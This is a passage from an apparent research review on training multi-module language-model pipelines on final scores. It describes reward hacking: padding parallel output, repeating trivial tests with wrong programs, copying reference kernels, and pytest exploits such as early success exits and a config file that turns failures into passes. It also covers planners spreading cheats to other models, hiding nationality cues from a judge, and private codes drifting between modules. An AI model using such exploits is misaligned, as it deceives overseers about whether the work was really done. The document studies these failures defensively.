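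The results do show that much of the parallel work was real. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts from the web, the orchestrator with its sub-agents scored 79.0, compared with 72.7 for the same model working alone, and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, the score rose from 60.6 to 78.4. Most of this gain may come from managing long texts, because a single agent that discarded old search results when it ran out of room scored 74.9.

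Neither result shows that every sub-agent was useful, since idle ones don't increase the number of critical steps. Rerunning tasks with some sub-agents' results removed would help test this. The question matters more as the number of sub-agents grows, and according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the same training method supports up to 300 in Kimi K2.6, compared with 100 in K2.5.

### A bonus that depends on a correct answer

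Other rewards for activity carry the same risk. In Zhang's examples, models make redundant tool calls when training rewards successful calls, and write longer messages when a judge grades each message. To discourage redundant calls, some methods reward a tool call only if the whole task succeeds.

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, used a similar condition to train one model to work in parallel. The system is not a pipeline. A single 8-billion-parameter model splits its own reasoning on a mathematics problem into threads, which run at the same time and then rejoin. A correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The bonus is

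$$\min\left(0.5\left(1-\frac{L_{\text{longest}}}{L_{\text{total}}}\right),\ 0.2\right)$$

where $L_{\text{total}}$ counts all the tokens and $L_{\text{longest}}$ counts those on the longest path through the run, which determines how long the user waits.

This bonus can still reward padding. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10,000 tokens without any threads. If it splits the same work so that the longest path is 6,000 tokens, it earns the full bonus of 0.2. It earns the same bonus if it keeps the 10,000-token path and adds about 6,700 tokens of useless parallel text, although the user waits as long as before.

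Lian and colleagues saw no clear evidence that their model did this, and they offer three reasons. The model had learned from good examples of parallel reasoning before reinforcement learning. Runs were limited to 40,000 tokens, which rules out thousands of threads. The bonus was small compared with the reward for a correct answer.

The token limit is probably the weakest of these reasons. The trained model's longest path averaged 13,200 tokens, and a run of that length could get the full bonus if its total were padded to 22,000. The small bonus is a better safeguard, but a habit that always earned the full bonus would still raise the expected reward as long as it lowered accuracy by less than a sixth, for example from 78% to 66%.

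Keeping the bonus small also required a change to GRPO. Suppose that all eight attempts at a problem are correct, four with a bonus of 0.2 and four with 0.1. Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half the attempts had been wrong. Lian and colleagues subtracted only the mean, which gives +0.05 and −0.05. They compared the two versions on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest:

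| | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 79.9% |
| Total tokens | 30,100 | 21,100 |
| Longest path | 18,700 | 16,900 |

The model looked much more parallel with the division, with a total length 1.61 times its longest path, compared with 1.25 times without it. But a model trained to reason sequentially needed 19,400 tokens on the same problems, so the real saving was only about 4%. Padding would produce numbers like these, and so would threads that accidentally repeat each other's work. Average lengths alone can't distinguish the two.

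Even the final version sometimes looked more efficient than it was. On the 2025 AIME problems, its total output was 1.18 times as long as its longest path, but it ran only 1.03 times as fast as the sequential model. Lian and colleagues attribute the gap to the overhead of planning the threads and to repeated work, since no thread has access to the others. They recommend comparing such a system's speed with that of a sequential model trained the same way, because the amount of parallel work in the system's output can rise without saving any time.

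## Raising the score without doing the task

A pipeline whose planner does the solver's work, or whose reader answers from memory, can still give correct answers. Training can also raise the score while the answers get worse, because no scorer checks everything. The best evidence comes from coding, where a program can pass its tests without doing what the user asked. Coding experiments also show that a cheat learned by one model can spread to models that never trained on the faulty scorer.

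### What each scorer leaves unchecked

| Scorer | What it does not check | Module that could exploit this |
|---|---|---|
| String match | How the pipeline found the answer and, if partial credit is possible, whether the answer settles on one candidate | The reader, by listing several candidates |
| Recall over a long list | How much of the list is irrelevant | The query writer, by searching for many guesses |
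| Unit tests | Inputs that the tests leave out, and often whether the tests ran properly | The coder, or a module that writes the tests |
| Judging model | Facts it can't verify and hints it doesn't notice | Any module whose output the judge reads |

The experiments below include exploits of unit tests and of a judging model. The exploits of string match and recall are possibilities inferred from how those scores work.

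Exact match gives no credit for hedging, but F1 does. Suppose a reader has narrowed a question down to $k$ equally likely one-word answers. If it names one of them, it earns $1/k$ on average. If it lists all of them, it earns

$$\frac{2}{k+1}$$

every time, because the list contains the whole correct answer and a fraction $1/k$ of its words are right. With two candidates, listing both earns 0.67 and choosing one earns 0.50. The penalty for overlong answers that Chen and colleagues used would limit this, but a list of two words might be short enough to escape it.

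Recall over a long list has a similar weakness. In the fact-checking pipeline of Ziems and colleagues, a claim that needs three pages leaves 97 of the 100 places free, and filling them with irrelevant passages doesn't lower the score. If it is unclear which of four films a claim refers to, the query writer could search for all four without using the notes to find out which one is meant. This does little harm if another program reads the whole list, but a person would have to sort through it.

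Wang and colleagues point out that when the scorer is a judging model, the model in training can learn to cater to the judge's biases, for example by writing longer or more flattering answers. The last module has the most obvious opportunity to game the score, but earlier modules may be able to do so too. In the privacy pipeline of Li and colleagues, a judge checks which items on a private list reached the outside model. The module that rewrites requests could raise the score by replacing the name of a small organisation with a description that identifies it just as well.

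In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each loan from its summary alone. A judging model penalised any allusion to the applicant's nationality. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the penalties fell to almost nothing, but the decisions still depended on nationality. The model had learned to describe the same finances less favourably for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the judge missed these hints.

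### Easy tests and wrong programs

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They are especially easy to exploit when the system being trained also writes the tests. Farquhar and colleagues studied this setup with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model received a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests for it, then received the problem again with its tests and wrote a program.

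The two steps had different rewards:

- **Tests.** A judging model gave each test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The reward was the average of these marks plus a term for writing the right number of tests. It had a tenth of the weight of the program's reward.
- **Program.** The reward was the fraction of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

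Neither reward depended on whether the tests covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximised the total reward over both steps, so the reward for the program also trained the test writing. For comparison, Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards but trained each step only on its own reward. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. They measured real performance with 10 to 20 good tests per problem, which they kept out of the reward.

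At the start, the tests were usually correct but rather narrow, and the programs contained obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps, the programs had improved under both methods, but the tests already differed. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a text, all the test inputs from ordinary training were single words or empty, while the comparison model's tests also included whole sentences.

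After about 500 steps, ordinary training produced almost useless tests. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, the model wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both input and expected output, and a program that returned the input unchanged. Later in training, it usually repeated one test ten times and wrote a program that always returned the same value. It earned a higher reward than the comparison runs but did worse on the good tests.

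The sorting example shows why this raised the score. Every copy of the test is valid and correct, so the judge gives it full marks. The wrong program, `return A`, is eight characters shorter than the correct one, `return sorted(A)`, and therefore scores 0.016 more. If one of the ten tests had used an unsorted list, the wrong program would have lost 0.1 and the correct one would have scored higher. The model could gain the extra 0.016 only by combining easy tests with a wrong program.

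Gemini had already trained so much on similar problems that further training would have taught it little, so Farquhar and colleagues made it start badly. They told it in both prompts that it was a "bad programmer" whose task was to write an incorrect solution. Gemini was therefore partly following instructions when it wrote wrong programs, and Farquhar and colleagues believe the prompts affected learning in subtle ways. But Gemini learned to write good programs in the comparison runs, which used the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain the result. The researchers also write that ordinary training leads to the exploit without these prompts, though they give no details of those runs.

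One model performed both steps, but in a pipeline of separately trained modules, a test writer that received the program's score would have the same incentive. Training only on the final score would also remove the small reward for correct tests, and the test writer could then change the expected outputs to match whatever the program returned.

### When only the cheat scores

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, describe how cheating can take over when a task is too hard for the model. They trained models to write kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. Each task came with a working reference version in PyTorch, a widely used software library, and the model had to replace it with a faster kernel. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored

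$$0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

where $T$ is the running time. A 7-billion-parameter model often cheated by copying the reference. In other cases, it wrote a broken kernel and added code that used the reference whenever the kernel failed. A copy gives correct results and runs as fast as the original, so it scores 1.3.

The following example uses invented scores to compare eight attempts by a weak model with eight by a stronger one. In each group, one attempt copies the reference and the other seven are honest. The weak model's honest attempts all fail. Four of the stronger model's honest attempts produce correct kernels, two slower than the reference and two faster.

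| Attempt | Weak model: score | Weak model: advantage | Stronger model: score | Stronger model: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 1.3 | +2.65 | 1.3 | +0.66 |
| Honest, 1.6 times as fast | – | – | 1.9 | +1.51 |
| Honest, 1.2 times as fast | – | – | 1.5 | +0.94 |
| Honest, 0.8 times as fast | – | – | 1.1 | +0.37 |
| Honest, 0.6 times as fast | – | – | 0.9 | +0.09 |
| Each failed attempt | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −1.19 |

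For the weak model, the mean score is 0.1625 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the copy's advantage is (1.3 − 0.1625)/0.43, or about 2.65, and it is the only attempt in the group with a positive advantage. As with the search agent's small reward for declining, the advantage would be the same if the copy scored only 0.1. Training makes all seven honest attempts less likely, even if one of them failed only because of a single syntax error.

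For the stronger model, the copy receives only 18% of the positive advantage. A cheat faces no honest competition much more often when the model is weak. If each honest attempt succeeds 2% of the time, a group with one cheat and seven honest attempts contains no honest success in 87% of cases. If each succeeds 30% of the time, the figure is 8%.

Baronio and colleagues switched to a 32-billion-parameter model for this reason, but it also cheated. On tasks that combined several operations, it wrote kernels for the easy ones and left the computationally heavy ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch. Judging by the table, a better model isn't enough because copying still has a positive advantage and scores higher than a genuine kernel that is slower than the reference. Baronio and colleagues therefore gave a score of 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations or contained the Python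 commands needed for the other tricks.

The scorer itself also had a fault. It ran the reference implementation just before the model's kernel, and the kernel's output could be assigned the same memory, which still held the correct results. A kernel that computed only part of the output could therefore pass. Running the model's kernel first fixed this.

This evidence comes from single models, and Baronio and colleagues offer the account of the weak model as a likely explanation but did not test it in a separate experiment. The problem could be worse in a pipeline, where an honest success may need every module to do its part. If three modules each succeed independently half of the time and all must succeed, only 12.5% of runs do. The last module might be able to cheat without the others. Rewarding that cheat would also make a useless plan from the same run more likely, as with the useless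 search that earned a reward from a lucky guess.

### Plans that tell another model to cheat

The module that learns an exploit doesn't have to be the one that carries it out. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained models to write code for a faulty scorer and then used them as planners for other coding models. The scorer used pytest, a program that runs tests on Python code. It loaded the files that a model submitted along with its solution, which made three exploits possible:

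- The code could end the test process with a success signal before any test failed.
- The code could return an object that Python treats as equal to everything.
- The model could add a configuration file that changed failures to passes in the test report.

Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of these exploits, passed the faulty scorer and failed a stricter one. The stricter scorer called the function directly and compared its outputs with the correct ones. They checked 400 flagged submissions by hand, and all were hacks.

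The models first trained on invented documents about the test environment, then underwent 500 steps of reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. Two of these models became the planners. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had mostly learned to add the configuration file, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had mostly learned to end the test process early. The coders received none of this training.

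About 68% of the Qwen planner's plans told the coder to add the configuration file, and nearly all of its hacking plans explicitly stated the purpose. The table shows the percentage of 163 new problems on which each coder, when paired with this planner, produced at least one hack.

| Coder | One attempt | Up to 16 attempts, same plan | Up to 16 attempts, revised plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.0% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
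| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

With an ordinary Qwen planner, no coder's cheating rate exceeded 1%. Every planner and coder received a prompt stating that pytest would load any extra files before running the tests. This was a strong hint, but it can't explain the difference in cheating rates because the ordinary planner and its coders received it too. The Gemma planner was much less effective, with a highest rate of 6.1%.

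Most plans to cheat did not produce a successful hack. Llama had the highest rate of successful hacks on a single attempt, 16.0%, although more than two thirds of the plans were to cheat. Rates were higher with up to 16 attempts partly because a problem counted as hacked if any attempt produced a hack.

The invented documents also mattered. In a related experiment, Hu and colleagues gave coding models examples of the trained models' code. Examples from models that had received only the documents or only reinforcement learning had almost no effect. With five examples from the Qwen model that had received both, 73.6% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were hacks, compared with 0.2% of GPT-5.5's. But a low rate on first attempts can be misleading. With three examples, GPT-5.5 went on to cheat on 14.5% of the problems where its first attempt had failed and it received the test results.

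### When a cheat spreads and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a cheat could survive after the model that introduced it had left. They arranged coders in a chain, in which each coder saw $k$ passing submissions from the one before. If a small fraction $x$ of the passing submissions are hacks, the next coder sees one with a probability of about $kx$. Suppose it then cheats with probability $\theta_1$, and that without hacked examples it never cheats and passes the tests with probability $u_0$. The fraction of hacks among its own passing submissions is about $Rx$, where

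$$R = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

A rare hack spreads if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying a hack, $R$ is 0.63 if the coder passes 80% of the time without hacked examples, and 1.67 if it passes 30% of the time. Cheating therefore spreads more easily between models with fixed weights when honest successes are rare, much as it did within one model during training.

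When the hacked code included comments that justified the cheat, the estimate of $R$ for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems was 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3). Without such comments, it was below 1. Hu and colleagues then mixed correct solutions into the pool from which each coder received its examples. They calculated that hacks should stop spreading once correct solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. Hacks became more common when no correct solutions were added, persisted when these made up 36% of the candidates, and declined when they made up 53% or 69%.

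A module that combines several solutions can also be less likely to produce a hacked one when an honest candidate passes the tests. Hu and colleagues gave the module four candidates, one of them from a trained model that cheats, and looked at problems where the cheating model's candidate passed the faulty tests. When no honest candidate passed, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a hacked final solution in 23% to 43% of cases, depending on the exploit, although many other models did so rarely or never. When at least one honest candidate passed, the rate was below 1% for every model.

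Code review reduced cheating in the planner and coder system. Prompting each coder to check whether its own solution was genuine made hacks rarer for every coder, but most still produced some. A separate reviewing model stopped most hacks, but most reviewers accepted more of them when told that the code had passed all its tests. The same could happen in any pipeline that shows a reviewer the faulty score.

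In the chain, a reviewer multiplies $R$ by the rate at which it accepts hacks divided by the rate at which it accepts other passing submissions. With $R$ at 3.4, the reviewer would have to accept hacks less than 29% as often as other passing submissions to stop a rare hack from spreading. Several reviewers let through almost no hacks when the planner and coder could respond to their objections, but even they rejected some genuine solutions.

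### Copying without any training

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how agents influence each other in use, without joint training or weight changes. The paper reports 17 preregistered experiments, meaning that Vaid recorded the design and planned analysis before running them. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them instances of the model gpt-5.6-luna.

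Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail that test. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs. An agent could act honestly by submitting the correct program anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat, for example by adding code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of 68 agents told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not told this. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work.

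Agents could learn from the record both that cheating was accepted and how to do it, and these two effects are hard to separate because honest code could never pass every test. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered, but most agents copied the cheat without it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. This is consistent with the success of the reviewers that Hu and colleagues tested, because they measured which hacks reached the user. A reviewer can stop a cheat from reaching the user but leave it in the record, where other agents will copy it. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

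Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within one conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and submissions were unlabelled. One planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the problem.

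Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study cheated more often after seeing one. Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so neither study is a good basis for ranking developers.

### The gap between these experiments and joint training

None of these four studies trained separate modules together on one final score. The test-writing experiment comes closest, since a reward for the program also changed how the model wrote tests, but the same model wrote both. Baronio and colleagues trained a single model. Hu and colleagues trained the cheating models alone before combining them with others, and Vaid trained none.

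The planner results suggest how often joint training would encounter hacks. If a coder cheats in 16% of runs and the runs are independent, 88% of groups of 12 runs contain at least one hack. On a hard problem, the hacked run may be the only one that passes. Outcome-only training on the same faulty scorer would then reinforce both recommending the cheat in the plan and carrying it out in the code. At Claude Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, only about 2% of groups would contain a hack.

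## Messages between modules that change their meaning during training

In the coding experiments, the planners used ordinary English to tell other models to cheat. When modules train together, the words they exchange can also change meaning, because a shared score rewards any message that the downstream module has learned to act on correctly. Small translation networks provided a clear example in 2019. The versions that kept their English close to normal scored best, so the change in meaning did not seem necessary for a high score.

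### Training together or with a frozen partner

Training an upstream module shifts the distribution of messages that downstream modules receive. If a downstream module is also being trained, it adapts to the new messages, and the upstream module then adapts to the changed downstream module. If one of the two is frozen, only the other can adapt.

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analysed a small game that shows where this can lead. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". An executor receives the message and presses a button. Both earn a reward if the button is red for a triangle or blue for a square, whatever the message was. Let $i$ be the probability that the instructor names the right button, and $e$ the probability that the executor presses the button named in the message. The expected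 reward is

$$ie + (1-i)(1-e)$$

The second term appears because two errors cancel out. Training changes $i$ at a rate proportional to $e - \tfrac12$, and $e$ at a rate proportional to $i - \tfrac12$. If $i + e$ starts above 1, both probabilities rise to 1 and the words keep their meaning. If it starts below 1, both fall to 0. The executor then presses blue whenever the message is "push red", but the pair still earns the full reward.

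Suppose that $i$ starts at 0.2 and $e$ at 0.7. The formulas give these results:

| What trains | Final $i$ | Final $e$ | Reward | Button pressed after "push red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Blue |
| Only the instructor | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Usually red |
| Only the executor | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | Blue |

Freezing the downstream module preserves the meaning of the messages, but it also limits the reward. Freezing the upstream module instead keeps the messages from changing, but the downstream module can still learn to reinterpret them.

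Meanings reverse in this game only if one of the two starts out worse than chance. Pretrained language models understand common words far better than that, so the game gives no reason to expect them to swap "yes" and "no". But a real vocabulary has thousands of words, many of which have little effect on the score, so there is more room for models to use them oddly.

### Translating French into German through English

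Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured the effect in a pipeline of two translation networks. The first translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both had learned from translated TED talks before Lee and colleagues trained them together on photograph captions. During this joint training, the second network learned to reproduce the correct German. The first learned by reinforcement learning, and its reward increased with the probability that the second network assigned to the correct German. This reward included no measure of the quality of the English.

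The captions also existed in English, so the researchers could grade the message separately from the final translation. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in a reference translation.

| Training on the captions | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second network only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
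| Both networks, no constraint on the English | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both, with rewards for fluency and for matching the photograph | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Unconstrained joint training raised the German score by 8.2 points and cut the English score by more than half. Training only the second network raised the German score by 6.1 points, so about three quarters of the gain did not require drift. The size of the remaining quarter is uncertain because it depends on three runs whose scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

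The drifted messages partly repeated words and partly used words in new ways. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The second network still translated this into a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt. In one run, the first network used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions whose English version contained "child". No training text linked the two words, so the networks must have developed this usage together.

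Lee and colleagues tried two constraints. A separate language model rewarded the first network for producing probable English, which improves fluency but doesn't guarantee the right meaning. In their example, a fluent sentence about democracy stands for two elephants and a lion. They therefore added a second reward from a network that judged whether the message fitted the photograph.

The constraints raised the final German score by up to 3.6 points above unconstrained training. A language model trained only on Wikipedia articles still raised the score to 26.88, so the gain did not come solely from the image captions in the training data of the language model in the table. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by confining the search to a more stable language. If so, the drift was partly a failure of training and was not necessary for better translation.

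Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, returned to the same task with a different training method. They repeated a cycle of three steps:

1. Copy both networks and train the copies together for 4,000 steps.
2. Train the original first network to imitate its copy's English for only 200 steps.
3. Train the original second network on the first network's new messages for 300 steps.

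The brief imitation is meant to pass on regular patterns and lose the oddities. In most cycles, a separate language model assigned the English a higher probability after imitation than before.

Lu and colleagues' networks started with scores of 29.39 for English and 15.68 for German. Ordinary joint training raised the German score to 27.11 and lowered the English score to 14.5, although the paper's text gives a smaller fall of 10.2 points. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score to 28.29 and kept the English score at 29.4. When the researchers stopped using it partway through training, the English deteriorated sharply while the German kept improving, so the pressure to drift remained.

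With the first network fixed, the German score reached only 22.02, achieving about 55% of the gain from joint training. The three-quarters figure is therefore specific to Lee and colleagues' experiment. A simpler remedy, which also did well, was to keep training the networks on the original TED talks during joint training. They then scored 27.35 for German and 29.73 for English.

### Using the same words for several tasks

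A word is harder to redefine if several tasks depend on it. Jacob and colleagues proved this for their button game by adding a second task with the colours reversed, so that the triangle required blue. Each task had its own instructor, and the two instructors shared one executor.

Suppose both instructors start with the same habits, which are wrong 80% of the time in the first task and right 80% of the time in the second. Their effects on the executor at first cancel out, so the outcome depends on the executor's own initial understanding. If that is better than chance, "push red" keeps its meaning. The proof covers only players whose behaviour depends on a single number, and it requires the instructors to start out identical.

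They also tested the idea in a strategy game, where an instructor chose commands and an executor controlled an army. The commands stayed in normal English because the instructor had to choose from 500 written by human players. But reinforcement learning rewarded only winning, so the executor could still change what the commands meant. The word "swordman" changed meaning in this way. Spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so an executor that built them when told to build swordsmen could win more often.

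Jacob and colleagues told executors to build particular units and recorded what they built. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over the unit types, came to 2.98 for an executor trained on one version of the rules and 1.98 for one trained on three. Training on several versions therefore reduced the drift but did not remove it. The second executor also won more games with an unfamiliar instructor, 60.7% compared with 48.4%, but this is weaker evidence because it had played three times as many games in total. After the same amount of play, the first executor won 59.2%.

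### What differs in today's models

The translation experiments are old, and their networks had a single layer of 256 units and learned English from TED talks. A modern language model has billions of parameters and has learned from vastly more text, and training usually penalises it for moving far from its starting point. These differences should make it less likely to make errors such as calling a child a punk. But outcome-only training still gives no reward for preserving the meaning of a message.

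Modules often share one set of weights, as in the fact-checking pipeline of Ziems and colleagues, so training one module to write messages also changes the model that reads them. It is unclear whether this makes drift more or less likely. Some messages go to a tool that is never trained, such as a fixed search engine, so training can't produce a private code between the query writer and the tool.

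Recent work on jointly trained language models usually reports final scores without checking whether messages keep their meaning. In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how well two modules remained compatible, which is a related property. In their system, one language model, the Engineer, writes a program that guides a second, the Solver, through simulated household tasks, so the message is code rather than prose. Both models learn from whether the task succeeds.

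When the researchers alternated between training the two models in long phases, the success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5% and then fell to 31.5%. To find out why, they tested one saved program with two versions of the Solver from successive phases of the decline.

| Solver | Success without the program | Success with the program | Effect of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 points |
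| Later version | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 points |

With the program, success fell by 47.5 points. The Solver's own loss of ability accounts for 34.5 of these and worse compatibility for the other 13. Wu, Lan and colleagues suspect that training with unsuitable programs also caused some of the loss of ability, but this comparison can't test that.

In one task, the Solver had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The saved program had a bug that kept it from detecting that the sponge had been cleaned, so it kept directing the Solver to find and clean the sponge again. The later Solver looped until it ran out of turns, although it finished in 14 turns without the program. The earlier Solver finished even with the faulty program, so the outcomes differed because the two Solvers responded differently to bad guidance.

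Wu, Lan and colleagues then trained both models on the same runs and coordinated their updates. This version reached 97.0%, compared with 90.5% when the Engineer stayed frozen. Joint training can work better than keeping one module frozen, but it can do far worse if each module spends too long adapting to an old version of the other.

Other results are mixed. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters!*, trained a planner for web tasks and froze the modules that carried out its plans and managed its memory. This system solved 68.3% of the tasks on Amazon's site, compared with 48.8% after joint training on shared weights. On Coursera it solved 38.1%, compared with 42.9% after joint training. Each site had only about 40 tasks, so the Coursera difference amounts to two tasks. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) uses a compromise, training first the executor with the planner frozen and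 then the planner with the executor frozen.

### Drift in a model's own reasoning

A model's written reasoning is a message to itself, so the writer and the reader always train together. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied this by training three small models to solve school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times by reinforcement learning on the final answer and five times by imitating worked solutions. Other models then received part of the reasoning, without the problem, and guessed which answer it led to.

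For the Llama and Gemma models, reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation training. This was true even when the reader was a model from another reinforcement learning run, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. The Qwen model's reasoning was not harder to follow. That model could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour, though three models are a small basis for this. They compared the two kinds of training only with each other, not with the untrained models, so some of the gap may come from imitation making the reasoning unusually clear.

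They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. This is compatible with the translation experiments, where constraints raised the score. The theorem concerns the best possible model within the limit, and a real training run may end far below that maximum, so a constraint can lower the maximum and still help training get closer to it.

The definition of drift also includes the final answer. A model that always answers correctly where people sometimes make mistakes counts as having drifted without limit, even if its reasoning is perfectly readable. The theorem therefore doesn't show that modules must give up readable messages to earn a higher score.

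### Useful conventions and private codes

Some changes in messages are improvements. Ziems and colleagues read examples from their fact-checking pipeline and found that the query writer had moved from full questions towards lists of keywords. For a claim about two actors in a Marvel web series, the untrained module wrote a complete question that retrieved none of the three relevant pages. After reinforcement learning, it wrote the query "Alex Wise Jessica Stroup Kyle Iron Fist Marvel Cinematic Universe", which retrieved all three.

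Training also changed the notes. One claim stated that Manning Field was named after the football player Eli Manning. The untrained note-taker recorded this as a key fact, although no search result had confirmed it. After training, the note-taker wrote that the search results did not mention it. The note-taker had begun to use the key-facts field to record what was still unverified, so the query writer could use this to choose the next search.

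Ziems and colleagues chose these examples from cases where reinforcement learning had beaten both the untrained and the prompt-optimised pipeline. The examples show that helpful changes occur, but not how often, and this selection would miss most harmful ones. At least one example is also ambiguous. A claim referred to the host of an unnamed show, and the query written after training included his name, Huell Howser. The name may have come from earlier search results, or the query writer may have supplied it from memory.

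Anyone who knows English can tell what the keyword queries are meant to find, and the search engine could use them without any training, whereas "punk" meant "child" only to the network that had learned the code. A change is more likely to be a useful convention if it would also help a reader that had not trained with the writer. A measure of fluent English would still count the keyword queries as drift, because they are less grammatical than the questions they replaced.

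The notes are a more borderline case. A person would understand the new entry about Manning Field, but a program that treated everything in the notes field as established fact would misinterpret it. The designer could fix this by changing the field's description to include open questions, since a convention does less harm when it is documented where other people and programs can find it.

Models can also develop shared codes without any change to their weights. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models were prompted to invent an efficient language for describing images, and other models often understood the resulting codes better than people did. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a code that two frozen models developed through changes to their prompts. That code is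 easier to inspect because it is written in plain text in the prompts.

Readable messages do not by themselves prevent a module's job from changing during training. The decomposer that Cao and colleagues trained put answers into its sub-questions in plain English, and the words kept their usual meaning. Farquhar and colleagues found that training on outcomes also led a summarising step to pass on an attribute that it should have withheld.

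*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing meaning more directly, by showing several agents the same events and checking whether they apply a term in the same way. Agents then rely only on terms that pass, and repeated tests can detect later drift. The method reduced disagreement by 51% with fine-tuned language models. Such a test would catch "punk" or "swordman" if someone included the word. It would not catch two modules that agree on a new meaning unless at least one agent in the test still used the old one.

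## What is lost when the data, the questions or a module changes

A pipeline can keep a high score even after the roles of its modules or the meanings of their messages have changed. One view is that these changes don't matter, because the modules are a means to a correct answer. A designer who divided the work by intuition may have divided it badly, and if training finds a better division, the developer should welcome it. The program-writing networks of Zenkner and colleagues support this view, because they solved more tasks when the decomposer departed from the reference subgoals.

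Cao and colleagues take the other side. They argue that designers choose roles partly for properties that the score leaves out. When the documents and a model's memory disagree, for example, they call the choice between them "a deployment decision, not an epistemic fact", so accuracy on the training questions can't settle it. They name several properties that drift puts at risk, but their experiments measure only some of them:

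| Property | Evidence from Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Answers that follow an updated corpus | Measured indirectly, by editing the passages a reader receives |
| Sub-questions that solvers can answer in parallel | Argued, with no measurement of running time |
| Work that cheaper solvers can do | Argued, with only one solver tested |
| Steps that someone can audit | Partly measured, by counting inserted names, but with no test of an auditor |
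| Transfer to new modules and new kinds of question | Argued |

The cost of drift depends on what changes after training, and by how much.

### When some of the facts change

Suppose two pipelines each answer 80% of the test questions correctly. The reader in one pipeline answers from the documents, and the reader in the other answers from memory. Then the correct answers to 20% of the questions change, and the documents are updated to match. Assume that the search tool finds the new passages as easily as the old ones, and that no wrong answer becomes right by accident.

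| Reader | Before the update | After it, graded on the new answers | After it, graded on the old answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the documents | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Uses its memory | 80% | 64% | 80% |

The original test can't distinguish the two pipelines. If the developer updates the documents but not the answer key, the test gives a higher score to the out-of-date reader.

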